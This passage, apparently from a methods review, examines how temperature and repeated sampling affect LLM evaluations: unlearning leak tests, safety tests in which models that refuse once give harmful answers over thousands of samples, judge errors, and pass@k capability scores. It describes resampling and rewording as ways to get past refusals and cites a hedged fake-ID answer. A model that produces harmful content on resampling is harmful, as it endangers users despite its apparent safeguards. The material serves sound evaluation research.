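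A low temperature can still hide a weaker memory. If the forgotten token were a tenth as likely as the top one at T = 1, it would come up about once in 100,000 samples at T = 0.2. So the leaks the team saw at T = 0.2 must have come mostly from tokens that were nearly as likely as the top one at T = 1.

The ranking of top-p and temperature also depends on the values the team chose. A top-p of 0.2 is a severe cut-off, and the study tested nothing between 0.8 and 1, a range that includes the 0.9 used by Scholten and colleagues. It also did not test temperatures above 1, which could make a model more likely to output information it only weakly retains. The results are good evidence that strong truncation suppresses leaks, but they do not establish that top-p matters more than temperature at every setting.

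A MUSE-News question about the price of a practical driving test in Northern Ireland (£45.50) shows the pattern described earlier, in which the first token of a forgotten fact makes the rest likely. In the leaking answers, "4" had an average probability of 0.18 after the pound sign, and the probabilities of later tokens rose to 0.64 and then 0.86. Reisizadeh and colleagues take this as a sign that the model still holds the fact. But memory isn't needed to explain part of the rise, because any model familiar with prices would expect a 0 after "£45.5". The digits near the start are better evidence, and comparing their probabilities with those from a model that never saw the article would make that evidence stronger.

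### The score of a model that never saw the data

For TOFU, the team did train such a comparison model, using data about the other 180 authors but not the 20 in the forget set. The table gives leak@k at T = 1 and top-p = 1 (no truncation). The last column shows how well each model answered questions about the authors it should remember.

| Model | k = 1 | k = 16 | k = 128 | Retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
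| Original, before unlearning | 0.288 | 0.723 | 0.886 | 0.369 |
| GradDiff | 0.261 | 0.653 | 0.835 | 0.364 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.558 | 0.745 | 0.369 |
| Retrained without the 20 authors | 0.169 | 0.447 | 0.622 | 0.382 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.373 | 0.552 | 0.350 |
| LoUK | 0.049 | 0.288 | 0.602 | 0.377 |
| RULE-GradDiff | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.041 | 0.397 |

The retrained model had no information about the 20 authors to leak, but it still scored 0.169 with one sample and 0.622 with 128. These scores are the benchmark's base rate, which a model can reach through guessing and some mistakes by the judge. A leak@128 of 0.6 is therefore not evidence of memory on its own.

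Many TOFU answers are easy to guess in 128 tries. In *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025) asked a retrained model what one author's father did for a living. Its most likely answers included videographer, dermatologist, dietitian and accountant, and the answers were similar for retrained models that started from different random seeds. With guesses this varied, some will be right. Other questions hint at the answer, such as one that asks how an author identifies in terms of gender, where the expected answer is that the author is part of the LGBTQ+ community.

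The retrained model also learns what TOFU's invented authors tend to be like. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained Phi-1.5 on between 100 and 500 multiple-choice questions about TOFU authors. Its accuracy rose significantly on questions it had not seen, although facts about one invented person should not help it answer questions about another. Feng and colleagues attribute this to spurious correlations in the dataset. A model can learn these from the retain set alone, so a retrained model is a better baseline than one that has never seen any of TOFU.

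The retrained model's chance of success varies widely across questions. If it were 16.9% on every question, 128 samples would find nearly all the answers. The score was 0.622, so some questions are easy to guess while others are almost never answered correctly.

After subtracting the retrained model's score as the base rate, the original model's excess was 0.119 at k = 1 and 0.264 at k = 128, while NPO's was 0.037 and 0.123. NPO therefore removed about two-thirds of the excess at k = 1 but only about half at k = 128. Subtraction is a crude correction because scores cannot exceed 1, so memory can add little to the score on an easily guessed question. It is still more informative than NPO's raw score of 0.745, which combines the effects of memory and guessing. BLUR-NPO scored below the retrained model at every k in the table, so its average shows no sign of remaining memory, even though more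 than half its questions produced a leak in 128 samples.

Comparing the models question by question can reveal memory that doesn't show up in the averages. One TOFU question asks for the full name of an author born in Tel Aviv on a certain date. The most revealing of the NPO model's 128 answers gave the right name, Moshe Ben-David, while the most revealing answer from the retrained model gave Amos Golan. An invented full name is hard to guess, so getting it right is much stronger evidence of memory than getting a profession right.

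Guesses were also sometimes correct on MUSE-News, for the bus route and for other questions. When asked how much data hackers had stolen from a Russian weapons-maker, the retrained model gave the correct answer, 100 gigabytes, in one of its 128 answers. It also gave the correct number of job cuts at Vodafone, 11,000. NPO scored 0.94 on this benchmark at k = 128, but some of that score may come from guesses like these. Guessing can inflate scores even more on multiple-choice tests, where picking at random among four options on each try gives a 94% chance of being right at least once in ten tries.

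### What a score far below the base rate means

Reisizadeh and colleagues propose an unlearning method called RULE. It samples 20 answers to each question in the forget set, keeps the ones that leak and trains the model to stop giving those as well. The team repeated this three times. RULE-GradDiff's leakage scores were 0.001 and 0.041, far below the retrained model's 0.169 and 0.622. It also had the highest retain-set score in the table, so the low leakage is not because the model stopped working.

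If the aim is to stop users from seeing the facts, this is a strong result for the questions and settings tested. It may not carry over to others, because RULE trained on the evaluation questions and used the evaluation's score to choose the leaking answers. Both the training and the test would miss a leak that the score does not detect. On MUSE-News, RULE trained on separate questions, and the results were much weaker (0.15 at k = 1 and 0.68 at k = 128). The model, the unlearning loss and the score also differed, so the overlap in questions may explain only part of the gap.

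A low score can also come from damage to the model. On the multiple-choice version of WMDP, NPO's accuracy stayed at 26% for every k, close to the 25% expected from one random guess. When the team added a fifth option, "Sorry, I don't know the answer", the NPO model chose it 94% of the time, compared with 12% for the original model. When the NPO model had to write its own answers, it often produced gibberish, which the judge scored as no leakage.

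If the aim is instead for the model to behave as though it had never seen the data, a score far below the base rate is a failure. Cho and colleagues found large differences of this kind on TOFU. Three retrained models assigned probabilities between 15% and 41% to the guess that the author's father was "a respected dermatologist in Taipei". After NPO, the probability was about one in ten trillion, because training had suppressed plausible guesses along with the facts.

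Cho and colleagues measured the whole difference between two models by sampling 100 answers per question from each, without truncation, and calculating how much less likely each model's answers were under the other model. Two models retrained with different random seeds differ slightly by this measure, which gives unlearning methods a realistic target. None of the five tested came close to it, and two moved the model further away as training went on.

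Such differences can reveal what a model was meant to forget. If a question has four plausible answers and the model avoids only one, an attacker can infer that the missing answer is the right one. *Forgetting by Rewriting* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026), a study mainly of image classifiers, therefore recommends comparing an unlearned model with a band of retrained ones. A score far above the band suggests that information remains, and one far below it means that the method erased more than retraining would have. Some developers may want unlearning to be detectable so that an outsider can check that it happened. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) treats this as a benefit and reports that its technique raised the audit scores of three methods on TOFU by more than 0.30.

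Even a score inside the band would not prove that the information is gone from the weights. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that, for any model, one can build another with the same outputs whose hidden layer also contains everything the original model had stored. Zero weights cut this information off from the output, so no number of samples at any temperature would reveal it. In a less artificial experiment, they edited an image classifier to remove a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model give a chosen wrong label. The edit cut the trigger's success rate to between 1.5% and 7.8%, but one to ten steps of further training brought it back.

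## Repeated-sampling experiments on refusals and harmful answers

Models that refuse harmful requests under greedy decoding often comply in some of their sampled answers. One model gave a harmful greedy answer to only 1.6% of a benchmark's requests, but 74% of them drew at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples. Such results are in one respect easier to interpret than unlearning results, because a harmful answer is a failure however the model arrived at it, so testers don't need a retrained model for comparison. But the results depend heavily on the judge's accuracy, because even a tiny error rate produces many false alarms over thousands of answers.

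### Ten thousand answers to each request

StrongREJECT is a benchmark of harmful requests, such as one for help with an email that tricks people into revealing their banking details. Angell and colleagues put 313 of its requests to five models, with no wording added to get around refusals. For each request, they collected one greedy answer and 10,000 answers sampled at T = 1 from each model, almost 16 million samples in all. A small language model trained for the benchmark judged the answers, with the cut-off of 0.75 mentioned earlier.

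| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Even for Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the count rose from one request to 56. Some of the answers behind these figures are hedged. For a request for a convincing fake ID or passport, one Llama-3.1-8B sample was a refusal. Another, which scored 0.75, contained a warning that fake IDs are illegal, followed by the general steps "for educational purposes".

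The last column counts every request that produced at least one harmful answer, whether one of its answers was harmful or 5,000 were. The 74% is therefore the share of requests that would produce a harmful answer at least once if 10,000 people each asked once, or if one person asked 10,000 times, at the settings tested. It is not the chance that a user receives a harmful answer.

The number of samples can also change which model looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B tied under greedy decoding. With 100 samples for each of 100 requests, Qwen gave at least one harmful answer to 17% of the requests and Llama to 11%. Llama's share passed Qwen's after about 1,000 samples per request and ended ten percentage points higher. Taking 100 samples mostly reveals requests with a harm rate above about 1 in 100, while taking 10,000 also reveals those with a rate near 1 in 10,000. Qwen therefore seems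 to have more requests where a harmful answer is fairly likely, and Llama more where it is possible but rare.

The expected number of harmful answers depends on the average harm rate, and a few requests with high rates can outweigh many with tiny ones. Llama's higher final score therefore does not make it the more dangerous model to deploy. To estimate how many harmful answers users will receive, testers should compare average rates. Counts at a stated number of samples are the better comparison for how many requests a persistent user could break.

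Rewording a request can have a larger effect than repeating it. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each request. With 100 samples, switching from the original request to its riskiest rewording raised the share of requests that got a harmful answer from 11% to 61% for Llama and from 17% to 64% for Qwen. Even 10,000 samples of one wording are therefore weak evidence of how the model responds to the same request in other words.

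Scholten and colleagues ran a similar test on 100 requests from another benchmark, JailbreakBench. They sampled 1,024 answers per request from three older models (Phi-1.5, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B), and a classifier estimated the probability that each answer was toxic. They plotted one example request for each model, and in each case the sampled answers were more toxic on average than the greedy answer. Their upper bounds on the chance of a toxic answer, calculated for all 100 requests, also showed that greedy decoding understated the risk.

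This supports the direction of the effect but is little evidence of its size. When a greedy answer scores close to zero, the sampled average can hardly be lower. The team also showed the results only in graphs and, as in its unlearning tests, did not state the temperature. It used the same truncation as in those tests, so the toxic answers did not depend on very unlikely tokens.

### Which temperature finds the most harm

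Angell and colleagues changed both the number of answers and the temperature in their comparison. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, separated the two in a small side experiment. They sent 100 undisguised requests from the HarmBench benchmark to four models, two of which had extra protection against harmful requests, and varied both the temperature and the number of answers.

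The table shows the share of requests with at least one harmful answer. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for T = 0.7 and the second for T = 1.

| Model | Greedy, one answer | 1 sample | 10 samples | 100 samples | 1,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 8% | 7% / 7% | 19% / 16% | 32% / 35% | 45% / 51% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16% | 12% / 12% | 31% / 31% | 44% / 56% | 61% / 71% |
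| Llama 3 8B, protected | 1% | 1% / 1% | 1% / 3% | 4% / 3% | 9% / 13% |
| Llama 2 7B, protected | 0% | 0% / 1% | 2% / 2% | 4% / 5% | 9% / 9% |

(The original table has only two values per model from 10 samples onwards. They are almost certainly for T = 0.7 and T = 1, because repeating a greedy answer would add little.)

When each request was asked only once, sampling produced harmful answers to no more requests than greedy decoding in three of the four models, and to one more request in the fourth. The large increases came from asking repeatedly. This suggests that the number of samples also caused most of the jump Angell and colleagues saw in Llama-3.1-8B.

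Temperature mattered more as the number of samples grew. With 1,000 samples, sampling at T = 1 revealed more harm than sampling at T = 0.7 in three models and the same amount in the fourth. For Gemma, T = 0.7 revealed more harm with 10 samples, but T = 1 revealed more with 100. Jeong's analysis predicts that this switch can happen when a benchmark mixes prompts that temperature affects differently.

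The evidence for the switch is weak. For Gemma, T = 0.7 led by three requests out of 100, but T = 1 was slightly ahead at 10 samples, 0.24 to 0.23, when the same experiment was measured by averaging the highest harm score found for each request. The gap for Llama 3.1 8B is more convincing, at 12 requests with 100 samples and 10 requests with 1,000. Beyer and colleagues call these results preliminary.

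They also tested Llama 3.1 8B at temperatures up to 2, with 1,000 samples per request. The average highest harm score peaked near T = 1, and above that the answers quickly became incoherent. This fits the earlier calculation for long harmful answers, which become harder to finish without an error as the temperature rises. For prompts that models had neither refused nor answered harmfully under greedy decoding, Howard and colleagues found that only 0.72% to 1.40% of the answers at T = 2 were harmful.

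Results for the same model differ greatly between experiments. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful greedy answers to 1.6% of the requests used by Angell and colleagues and 16% of those used by Beyer and colleagues. After 100 samples at T = 1, the shares were 11% and 56%. Both teams used the StrongREJECT judge, but with different requests and different stated cut-offs for harm (0.75 and 0.5). Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that conclusions about which system is safer often rest on comparing success rates that measure different things. A tester would make this mistake by using figures like 11% and 56%, taken from separate experiments, to conclude that one model is safer than another.

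### How often the label changes from run to run

To test whether repeated runs give the same verdict on a prompt, Larsen put 876 harmful requests to four models at four temperatures, with five random seeds at each. A seed is the number that starts a program's random choices, so each one gives a fresh sample. Larsen used no truncation, and a judge labelled each of the 70,080 answers as refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The table shows the share of prompts whose label changed at least once across the five seeds.

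| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 0 | 4.9% | 12.0% | 5.1% | 9.2% |
| T = 0.3 | 9.9% | 17.6% | 12.7% | 15.4% |
| T = 0.7 | 11.3% | 18.6% | 17.2% | 20.1% |
| T = 1 | 12.6% | 18.4% | 23.6% | 22.8% |

Changes became more common as the temperature rose, though for Qwen 3 nearly all of the increase occurred by T = 0.3. Answers did not become more harmful on average. Full compliance was least common at T = 1, at 3.0% of answers. Larsen suggests this may be because some answers became too incoherent to help with the request.

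Many of the changes were between neighbouring labels, such as partial and full compliance. Across all 20 combinations of temperature and seed, the label changed at least once for 24.9% of prompts on average. Counting partial compliance as full compliance cut this to 17.8%, and counting it as refusal cut it to 11.4%. Larsen also sorted the prompts by keyword. The most common label covered fewer than 80% of the answers for 89% of copyright requests, but for none of the 15 requests about self-harm. A benchmark's overall instability can therefore depend on how many borderline requests it contains.

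The judge also added noise because it ran at its default temperature of 1. Qwen 2.5 gave identical text in all five greedy runs for 154 prompts, yet the judge gave mixed labels for nine of those prompts. For Llama 3.1 8B, this happened with only one of 643 such prompts. Running the judge greedily can reduce this noise, but a greedy judge can still repeat the same mistake.

Larsen also calculated how many samples a tester needs for a stable label. For Llama 3.1 8B at T = 1, a single answer matched the majority label of the five runs 90.3% of the time, and the majority label of three answers matched it 94.8% of the time. Under greedy decoding, a single answer matched the majority label 98.7% of the time. Larsen recommends at least three samples per prompt for 95% reliability when pooling across temperatures.

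That advice applies only when the tester wants to measure what the model usually does. If a model complies with a request once in 100 tries, the majority label will almost always be "refusal", and more samples will only make the tester surer of it. The high agreement under greedy decoding shows that the result is repeatable, but greedy decoding can still miss rare harmful answers.

The same limitation affects Larsen's estimate of how quickly a user can get a compliant answer by asking again. Among the 454 combinations of prompt and model with at least one compliant answer, the median expected number of tries was two. But each combination had only 20 answers, so the lowest nonzero compliance rate it could show was 5%. Most requests with a true compliance rate of 1 in 1,000 would have produced no compliant answers and been left out of the calculation.

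### Judge errors when harm is rare

The effect of judge errors on a measured harm rate follows from a short formula. Let r be the true harm rate, s the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and f the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give the rate the judge will report, which in this notation is

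reported rate = s·r + f·(1 − r)

Suppose the judge catches every harmful answer and wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000.

| True harm rate | Reported rate | Share of flagged answers that are harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.1% | 99% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 50% |
| 0.01% | 0.11% | 9% |

A judge this accurate is good enough when harm is common, but when the true rate is 1 in 10,000, the reported rate is eleven times the true rate. Missing half of the harmful answers would only halve their contribution to the reported rate, so false alarms are the larger source of error when harm is this rare.

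Subtracting the expected false alarms works only if the tester knows the judge's false-alarm rate, f, very precisely. Checking the judge on 10,000 harmless answers would turn up about ten mistakes, give or take three, so the estimate of f would be uncertain by about 0.03 percentage points, three times the harm rate in question.

Having people read the flagged answers is more practical. Among 100,000 answers with a true harm rate of 1 in 10,000, the judge would flag about ten harmful answers and 100 harmless ones. Reading those 110 answers would remove the false alarms but would not reveal any harmful answers the judge missed.

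False alarms accumulate even faster when a tester counts requests with at least one flagged answer. With 10,000 samples per request and independent errors, a judge that wrongly flags one answer in 10,000 would mark 63% of requests as broken for a perfectly safe model. Angell and colleagues report almost exactly this figure for Qwen2.5-7B.

Their results for Olmo-3-7B suggest that the judge is more accurate than that, at least on some models. It flagged none of the roughly 2.6 million answers to 257 of the 313 requests, so it raised no false alarms on those answers. If false alarms were no more widespread across requests for Llama-3.1-8B, they could explain at most 17.9 of its 74 percentage points. But a judge's error rate can vary with a model's style, so the Olmo result doesn't establish that the judge is as accurate for Llama or Qwen. Angell and colleagues acknowledge judge error as a limitation.

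### What people find in the flagged answers

In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labelled 6,642 answers that the StrongREJECT judge had flagged with a score above 0.5. The paper gives conflicting figures for how many were harmful. It counts 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless answers, which would make 22% harmful, but it gives the harmful share as 78%. It also reports fewer answers at each higher level of harm, which fits the 22% figure. If 22% is correct, a single flag is weak evidence that a model gave a harmful answer. However, many of these answers came from prompts designed to get around refusals, and the share could differ for plain requests.

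The same study tested four other judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers. Their accuracy was often close to the 50% expected from random guessing. On plain requests to Llama-3.1-8B, the HarmBench judge was right only 45% of the time. One judge had already flagged every answer in the subset, which excluded easy cases such as one-line refusals, so these results don't show that judges are no better than chance in general. But the difficult cases determine the outcome of a repeated-sampling test, because a single flagged answer is enough to count a request as broken.

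Adding more judges may not solve the problem. For several types of request, the judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong. The paper recommends collecting several flagged answers before counting a request as broken. This helps when errors are random, but not when a judge consistently misreads one kind of answer.

In *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that accept audio, the judge missed only 3 of 186 unsafe answers but flagged 43 of 314 safe ones as unsafe. All 43 began with a clear refusal and then gave harmless material on the same subject, such as advice on prevention. If a model often refuses this way, sampling a single request repeatedly could produce many false flags.

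Incoherent text causes a different kind of error. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B at T = 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running models locally. In the main benchmark, with one answer per request, none of their three judging methods detected any harm. With 100 answers per request, the methods gave widely different results.

| Judging method | Requests counted as broken after 100 answers |
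|---|---|
| No stock refusal phrase in the answer | 100% |
| Classifier trained on human preferences | 80% |
| Language model following StrongREJECT's written criteria | 50% |
| Informal reading by a person | about 42% |

The keyword method counts any answer without a listed refusal phrase as a success, so gibberish passes. Nguyen and colleagues found incoherent answers that contained words from the request, and warn that a judge may score such text highly. The human reading relied on one person's subjective criteria, so the 42% is a rough figure. It still suggests that repeating a request was enough to get harmful answers to about 20 of 50 requests that the model had refused when asked once.

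Nonsense can also lower the measured rate of harmful answers, because a judge that looks for useful information will treat a garbled answer as harmless even if the model had started to comply. Larsen's judge, for example, had no label for incoherent text. Testers can avoid this by scoring coherence separately, as Angell and colleagues did in their tests of flattery and invented facts. They counted an answer only if it scored at least 50 out of 100 for both coherence and the behaviour in question.

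If a judge makes more mistakes on less coherent text, its errors can look like an effect of temperature. Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer, and the judge wrongly flags 0.1% of its answers at T = 0.7 and 0.3% at T = 1. With 100 samples per request, the tester would count about 10% of requests as broken at the lower temperature and 26% at the higher one. That gap is larger than the one Beyer and colleagues measured for Llama 3.1 8B at 100 samples. A tester who compares temperatures therefore needs people to check flagged answers from each temperature.

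## Capability tests: how temperature changes measured skill

In a capability test, the rare output of interest is a correct answer to a hard problem. Scoring is usually more reliable than in tests for harm, because a program can run code against test cases or compare a number with the known solution. But temperature can still change a score by 15 points or more, and a temperature that works well for one attempt per problem may work poorly for a hundred.

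### How pass@k works

In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) introduced Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs, and tested it on 164 hand-written programming problems. An answer counted as correct if it passed the problem's unit tests, small automatic checks of what the code does. The team measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. They drew 200 answers per problem and used the same estimator as leak@k, counting correct answers instead of leaks.

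A simpler method uses the share of correct answers as the success rate p in 1 − (1 − p)^k, but Chen and colleagues show that this is biased. One of their example problems had a success rate of 0.005, so its true pass@100 is 39%. With 200 samples, the simpler method would give 33% on average, while their estimator would average the true value.

*Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026) calculates the worst-case sampling error and concludes that two to four times k samples per problem are enough for a stable benchmark score.

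### Why more attempts often favour a higher temperature

For a Codex model with 679 million parameters, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. Chen and colleagues attribute this to answers being more diverse at higher temperatures. Jeong's mathematical analysis showed that the shift comes from the mix of problems in the benchmark, so diversity can't be the whole explanation. Jeong also proves that if raising the temperature always helps harder problems proportionally more (or hurts them less), and each pass@k curve has a single peak, then the best temperature cannot fall as k grows.

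The number of attempts determines which problems affect the score. With 100 attempts (k = 100), a model will almost certainly solve a problem it gets right half the time and fail one it gets right once in 100,000 tries. Doubling the second success rate hardly changes the score, but doubling a success rate of 1% raises the chance of solving the problem from 63% to 87%. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz, 2026) calculates that at k = 100, the problems that matter most have success rates between about 0.16% and 3%.

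They also tested four newer models, including Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS 20B, on programming, mathematics and questions about what characters in a story believe. They typically drew 1,500 answers per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. Nearly every question followed one of two patterns. If greedy decoding solved the question, the success rate started at 100% and fell as the temperature rose. If it failed, the rate started at zero, rose to a single peak and then fell.

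On many easy questions in the second group, the model did best at a temperature just above zero. Its most likely answer was wrong, but a little randomness was enough to produce the right one. A test at temperature zero would score these questions as failures even though the model can solve them in a few tries.

### Do different temperatures solve different problems?

In *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025) tested four Qwen3 models on five reasoning benchmarks. They drew 1,024 answers per question at each temperature from 0.1 to 1.2, in steps of 0.1, plus one greedy answer. Counting a question as solved if any temperature solved it gave scores 7.3 points higher on average than using only the 1,024 answers at T = 0.6.

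In that comparison, the mixed temperatures had about 12 times as many answers. The team ran a fairer test with Qwen3-4B on the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME. Increasing the number of answers at T = 0.7 from 1,024 to 13,312 solved no further problems, once a language model had checked the reasoning behind the rare correct answers. Spreading the samples across temperatures raised the score by 6.7 points, or two problems. This is evidence that temperature can matter more than extra samples, but it comes from one model and a very small test.

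Some of the differences between temperatures may also be due to chance. On one problem, the model succeeded in 2 of 1,024 attempts at T = 0.7 and in none at T = 0.9. If the true success rate were 2 in 1,024 at both temperatures, 1,024 attempts would produce no successes about 14% of the time. Across 30 problems and a dozen temperatures, a few such gaps would appear by chance.

Orly and colleagues found that mixing temperatures helps little if the tester first tunes a single temperature to the number of attempts, k. The best possible mix beat each fixed temperature by about 10% for at least some values of k, but for every k, at least one fixed temperature came close to the best mix.

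A simplified case with two questions shows why. Suppose each question has a 1% success rate at its own best temperature and almost zero at the other's. A tester who makes 100 attempts per question, split evenly between the two temperatures, gets only 50 useful attempts at each question and a 39% chance of solving it. If an intermediate temperature gives both questions a 0.7% success rate, using it for all 100 attempts gives a 50% chance. When successes are rare, splitting the attempts is better only if the success rate at the best temperature is more than twice the rate at the intermediate one.

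### One attempt per problem

The Codex result suggests using a low temperature for pass@1, but the effect of temperature varies among newer models. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B's average accuracy was nearly the same at every temperature they tried. Temperature mattered more for Phi-4 in *The Communication Bottleneck* (2026), which tested whether models could write out nested expressions and then recover them. Phi-4 got 35.7% right with greedy decoding, compared with 13.9% at T = 1. Most of the loss was on deeply nested expressions, while accuracy on the shallowest ones hardly changed.

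Reasoning models, which write out long workings before they answer, can do badly under greedy decoding because they may start repeating themselves and never finish. In *Training-Free Prompt Selection for Efficient Reinforcement Learning With Partial Rollouts*, Jiang, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested two small mathematics models on two problem sets. Between 26% and 32% of the greedy answers reached the length limit without finishing, and most of those repeated a fixed string of words. A test that marks such answers wrong is partly measuring how often the model falls into repetition.

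*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) avoided greedy decoding when evaluating its reasoning model because it caused more repetition and made scores vary considerably between versions of the model saved during training. It instead sampled at T = 0.6 with a top-p of 0.95, drew between 4 and 64 answers per question, and reported the average accuracy as pass@1. *A State-Transition Framework for Efficient LLM Reasoning* (2026) tried the same temperature on its own models and found less repetition and higher accuracy than with greedy decoding. It still used greedy decoding for its main results, partly to avoid overstating performance, but this understates the accuracy that users who sample would get.

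*It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) tested much higher temperatures, running four models at 1.99 or 2. The models repeated whole responses less often, but accuracy dropped substantially for most of them. One of DeepSeek-V3's two runs produced nonsense and was excluded, so the average for that model understates the damage.

### Seeds, temperatures and rankings

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine small reasoning models with 20 random seeds each. Changing only the seed moved pass@1 by up to 15 points on the 2024 AIME and 13 points on AMC 2023, another mathematics competition. The AIME test has only 30 problems and the AMC test 40, so each extra correct answer adds 3.3 points on AIME and 2.5 on AMC.

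Noise this large can reverse a ranking. Over ten seeds, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B averaged 28.7% on the 2024 AIME (standard deviation 4.8 points), and DeepScaleR, a further-trained version, averaged 37.0% (standard deviation 6.6 points). If a tester ran each model once, the weaker one would score higher about 15% of the time, assuming the scores follow a bell curve. Three other versions, called Open-RS, were reported to score much higher than the original model, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no statistically significant improvement when they averaged over ten seeds.

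Temperature had a similarly large effect. With top-p fixed at 0.9, changing the temperature between 0 and 1 moved a model's average score by up to 15 points. Higher temperatures tended to give the best accuracy but also more variation between seeds. Changing top-p at a temperature of 0.8 moved scores by up to 8 points. Averaging over seeds removes much of the noise, but it doesn't correct for a temperature that suits one model better than another.

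Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend running small benchmarks with at least ten seeds and reporting the mean and standard deviation. Even then, the result describes one trained model and may not apply to other models trained the same way. In *Projected Distillation* (2026), three training runs of the same method scored 74.9%, 31.1% and 68.8% on 500 mathematics problems. Scores varied about fifty times as much between training runs as they did when one model was sampled repeatedly.

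### Choosing a temperature for each model or task

Using one temperature for every model can favour the models that happen to perform well at it. Hochlehnert and colleagues therefore advise testers to tune the temperature separately for each model and then keep it fixed across tasks. The tuning should use questions that are not in the test. *Performance Review on LLM for solving leetcode problems* (2025) instead reports each model's best pass@k across all the temperatures tested, which can inflate the score.

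*Optimizing Temperature for Language Models with Multi-Sample Inference* (Du, Yang and Welleck, 2025) proposes a way to choose the temperature without knowing the correct answers. The method, TURN, measures entropy, which is low when a model strongly favours one next token and high when it spreads probability over many. As temperature increases, the average entropy of sampled text rises slowly, then sharply. Du and colleagues found that the sharp rise is much smaller when the model has to follow its greedy answer while entropy is measured at the same temperatures. They conclude that the rise comes mainly from errors building up in the text, because one poor token makes further poor tokens more likely.

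TURN plots the logarithm of entropy against temperature and picks the temperature where the curve starts to bend upwards. It adds 0.1 if a test requires only one correct answer among many, because such a test tolerates more bad answers. It chooses one temperature for each combination of model and task, so every question in a task still gets the same setting.

The team tested TURN on 13 models for mathematics and 13 for programming, sampling 128 answers per problem. They used unit tests to find a correct answer in programming and took the most common answer as final in mathematics (majority voting). The temperature TURN chose gave accuracy within two points of the best for 12 of the 13 mathematics models and 11 of the 13 programming models.

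TURN beat the best single temperature used for all models by only 0.5 points in mathematics and 0.4 in programming. A poor fixed temperature lowered scores far more. At T = 0.1, programming scores averaged 22.5 points below the best available. General-purpose models tended to do best at temperatures of about 0.5 to 0.7, and models trained for the specific task at about 0.9 to 1.1.

### Dangerous skills that appear rarely

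Some capability tests ask whether a model could help someone cause serious harm, for instance by breaking into a computer network or making a biological weapon. The greatest risk may come from a skill that the model shows only once in many attempts. If a model had a 0.5% chance of solving each of 50 tasks per attempt, as in the Codex problem described earlier, it would fail all 50 tasks 78% of the time when given one attempt at each. With 100 attempts at each, it would solve about 20.

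A low temperature can hide the same skill even when the tester makes many attempts. The loss of 22.5 points at T = 0.1 came from a test with 128 attempts per problem. If the model's most likely approach is wrong, sampling near T = 0 mostly repeats the same mistake, so a failed test at a low temperature is weak evidence that the model lacks the skill.

For a stress test, the tester should choose a temperature suited to the planned number of attempts. The tester could tune it on similar harmless tasks, whose difficulty may not need to match exactly. Orly and colleagues tuned temperatures on artificially skewed mixes of easy and hard questions, then scored them on the original mix. Even with the most heavily skewed mixes, about 90% of the choices reduced performance by less than 10%. But they reweighted questions from the same benchmarks, so this doesn't show that a temperature tuned on ordinary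 programming would suit a hacking test. If no suitable tasks are available, the tester can reasonably spread attempts evenly over a range of temperatures. In the same study, this usually did slightly worse than a well-tuned temperature.

### Lucky guesses on multiple-choice tests

Many attempts can also make a model look more knowledgeable than it is. Ten independent random guesses on a four-option question are all wrong with probability 0.75^10, or 5.6%, so a model with no relevant knowledge could score 94% on pass@10. This matters for tests of hazardous knowledge such as WMDP.

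Temperature affects the size of this error because it changes how varied the guesses are. Suppose a model has no knowledge of the subject and, whatever the question, picks option B 85% of the time and each other option 5% of the time at T = 1. The correct answers are spread evenly over the four letters.

| Temperature | Chance of choosing B | Pass@1 | Pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 100% | 25% | 25% |
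| T = 0.5 | 99% | 25% | 28% |
| T = 1 | 85% | 25% | 55% |
| T = 2 | 58% | 25% | 83% |
| Very high T | 25% | 25% | 94% |

Pass@10 more than triples between greedy decoding and very high temperatures, even though the model is only guessing at every temperature. Pass@1 stays at 25%, so average accuracy across samples is a better measure of knowledge here. Testers who still report pass@k should also report the chance score for the same k, which depends on how varied the model's guesses are.

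Lucky guesses are less likely on questions without listed options, but they still happen. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 uniformly random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time, and 13,312 guesses almost always would. When Wu and colleagues increased the number of attempts, the model reached some new correct answers, but the check of its reasoning rejected them as guesses. Unit tests are much harder to pass by luck, because the program has to give the right output in several cases.

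### When someone can recognise the correct answer

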